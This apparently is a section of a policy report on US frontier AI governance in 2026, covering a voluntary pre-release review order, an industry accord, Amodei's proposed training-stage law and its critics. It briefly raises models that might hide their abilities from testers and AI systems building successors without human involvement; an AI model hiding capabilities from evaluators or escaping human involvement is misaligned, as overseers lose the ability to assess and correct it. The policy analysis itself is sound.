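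Forethought mentions a hybrid in which the government would do the most expensive work. A central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The state would control the largest training runs, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. However, each company that received the weights would be another place someone could steal them from.

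### Review before release

The lightest of the four forms examines models without restricting researchers. The United States adopted a voluntary version on 2 June 2026, in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the NSA uses a secret test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and officials help choose the trusted partners who receive early access. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

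An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump postponed signing it because he worried about losing ground to China. The administration changed its mind about safety measures partly because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had limited its release.

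The government finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. Critics objected that nobody keeps the safety tests for cars or medicines secret. Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that no one can yet certify a model as safe. The government's real use for the framework is to learn early about model abilities it might need for attack or defence. That is a sensible reason to hide particular results, but outsiders still cannot judge whether the review is any good.

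A voluntary scheme can also put pressure on companies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Later in June the government used compulsory powers to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners.

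In September the administration moved further towards self-regulation when six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal safety controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

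### Amodei's proposal

A review just before release comes too late for some dangers. A company may already have used the model for months to do its own research, and a spy may have stolen it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes a law that would apply from the start of training. It would cover only frontier companies, and Diario TI summarises its five principles:

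- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
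- Regulators would stop models from passing certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match.

The waiting period, the most unusual part, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Staff could still use older models during the wait, so the company would lose less than 90 days of progress. But the American lead over China may be only about seven months, and a company that waited after each of several models could lose much of it. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the law with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres.

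He prefers limiting what models can do to limiting compute, which makes sense after Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs. But the essay does not say where to set the limits, and testers would have to measure abilities that a model might hide. Anthropic has tried some of the ideas. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

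Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, argues that slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. If careful work cannot do that, a law requiring every company to match Anthropic's practices would be inadequate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cold reception outside Anthropic.

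The plan would do little for secrecy, because researchers could still change jobs and the outside evaluators would add to the number of insiders. But it would let the state stop a training run before there is a model to steal or release, a power that the June order withholds.

Congress may not be able to pass binding AI rules before the next presidential election. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* expects that a bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but that Trump would veto binding rules. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

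A narrower law has a better chance of passing. 80,000 Hours thinks both parties might support making companies protect their weights against China before they train more powerful models. This would leave the research in private hands and the researchers free to resign, but it would address the risk of theft, which review before release does not.
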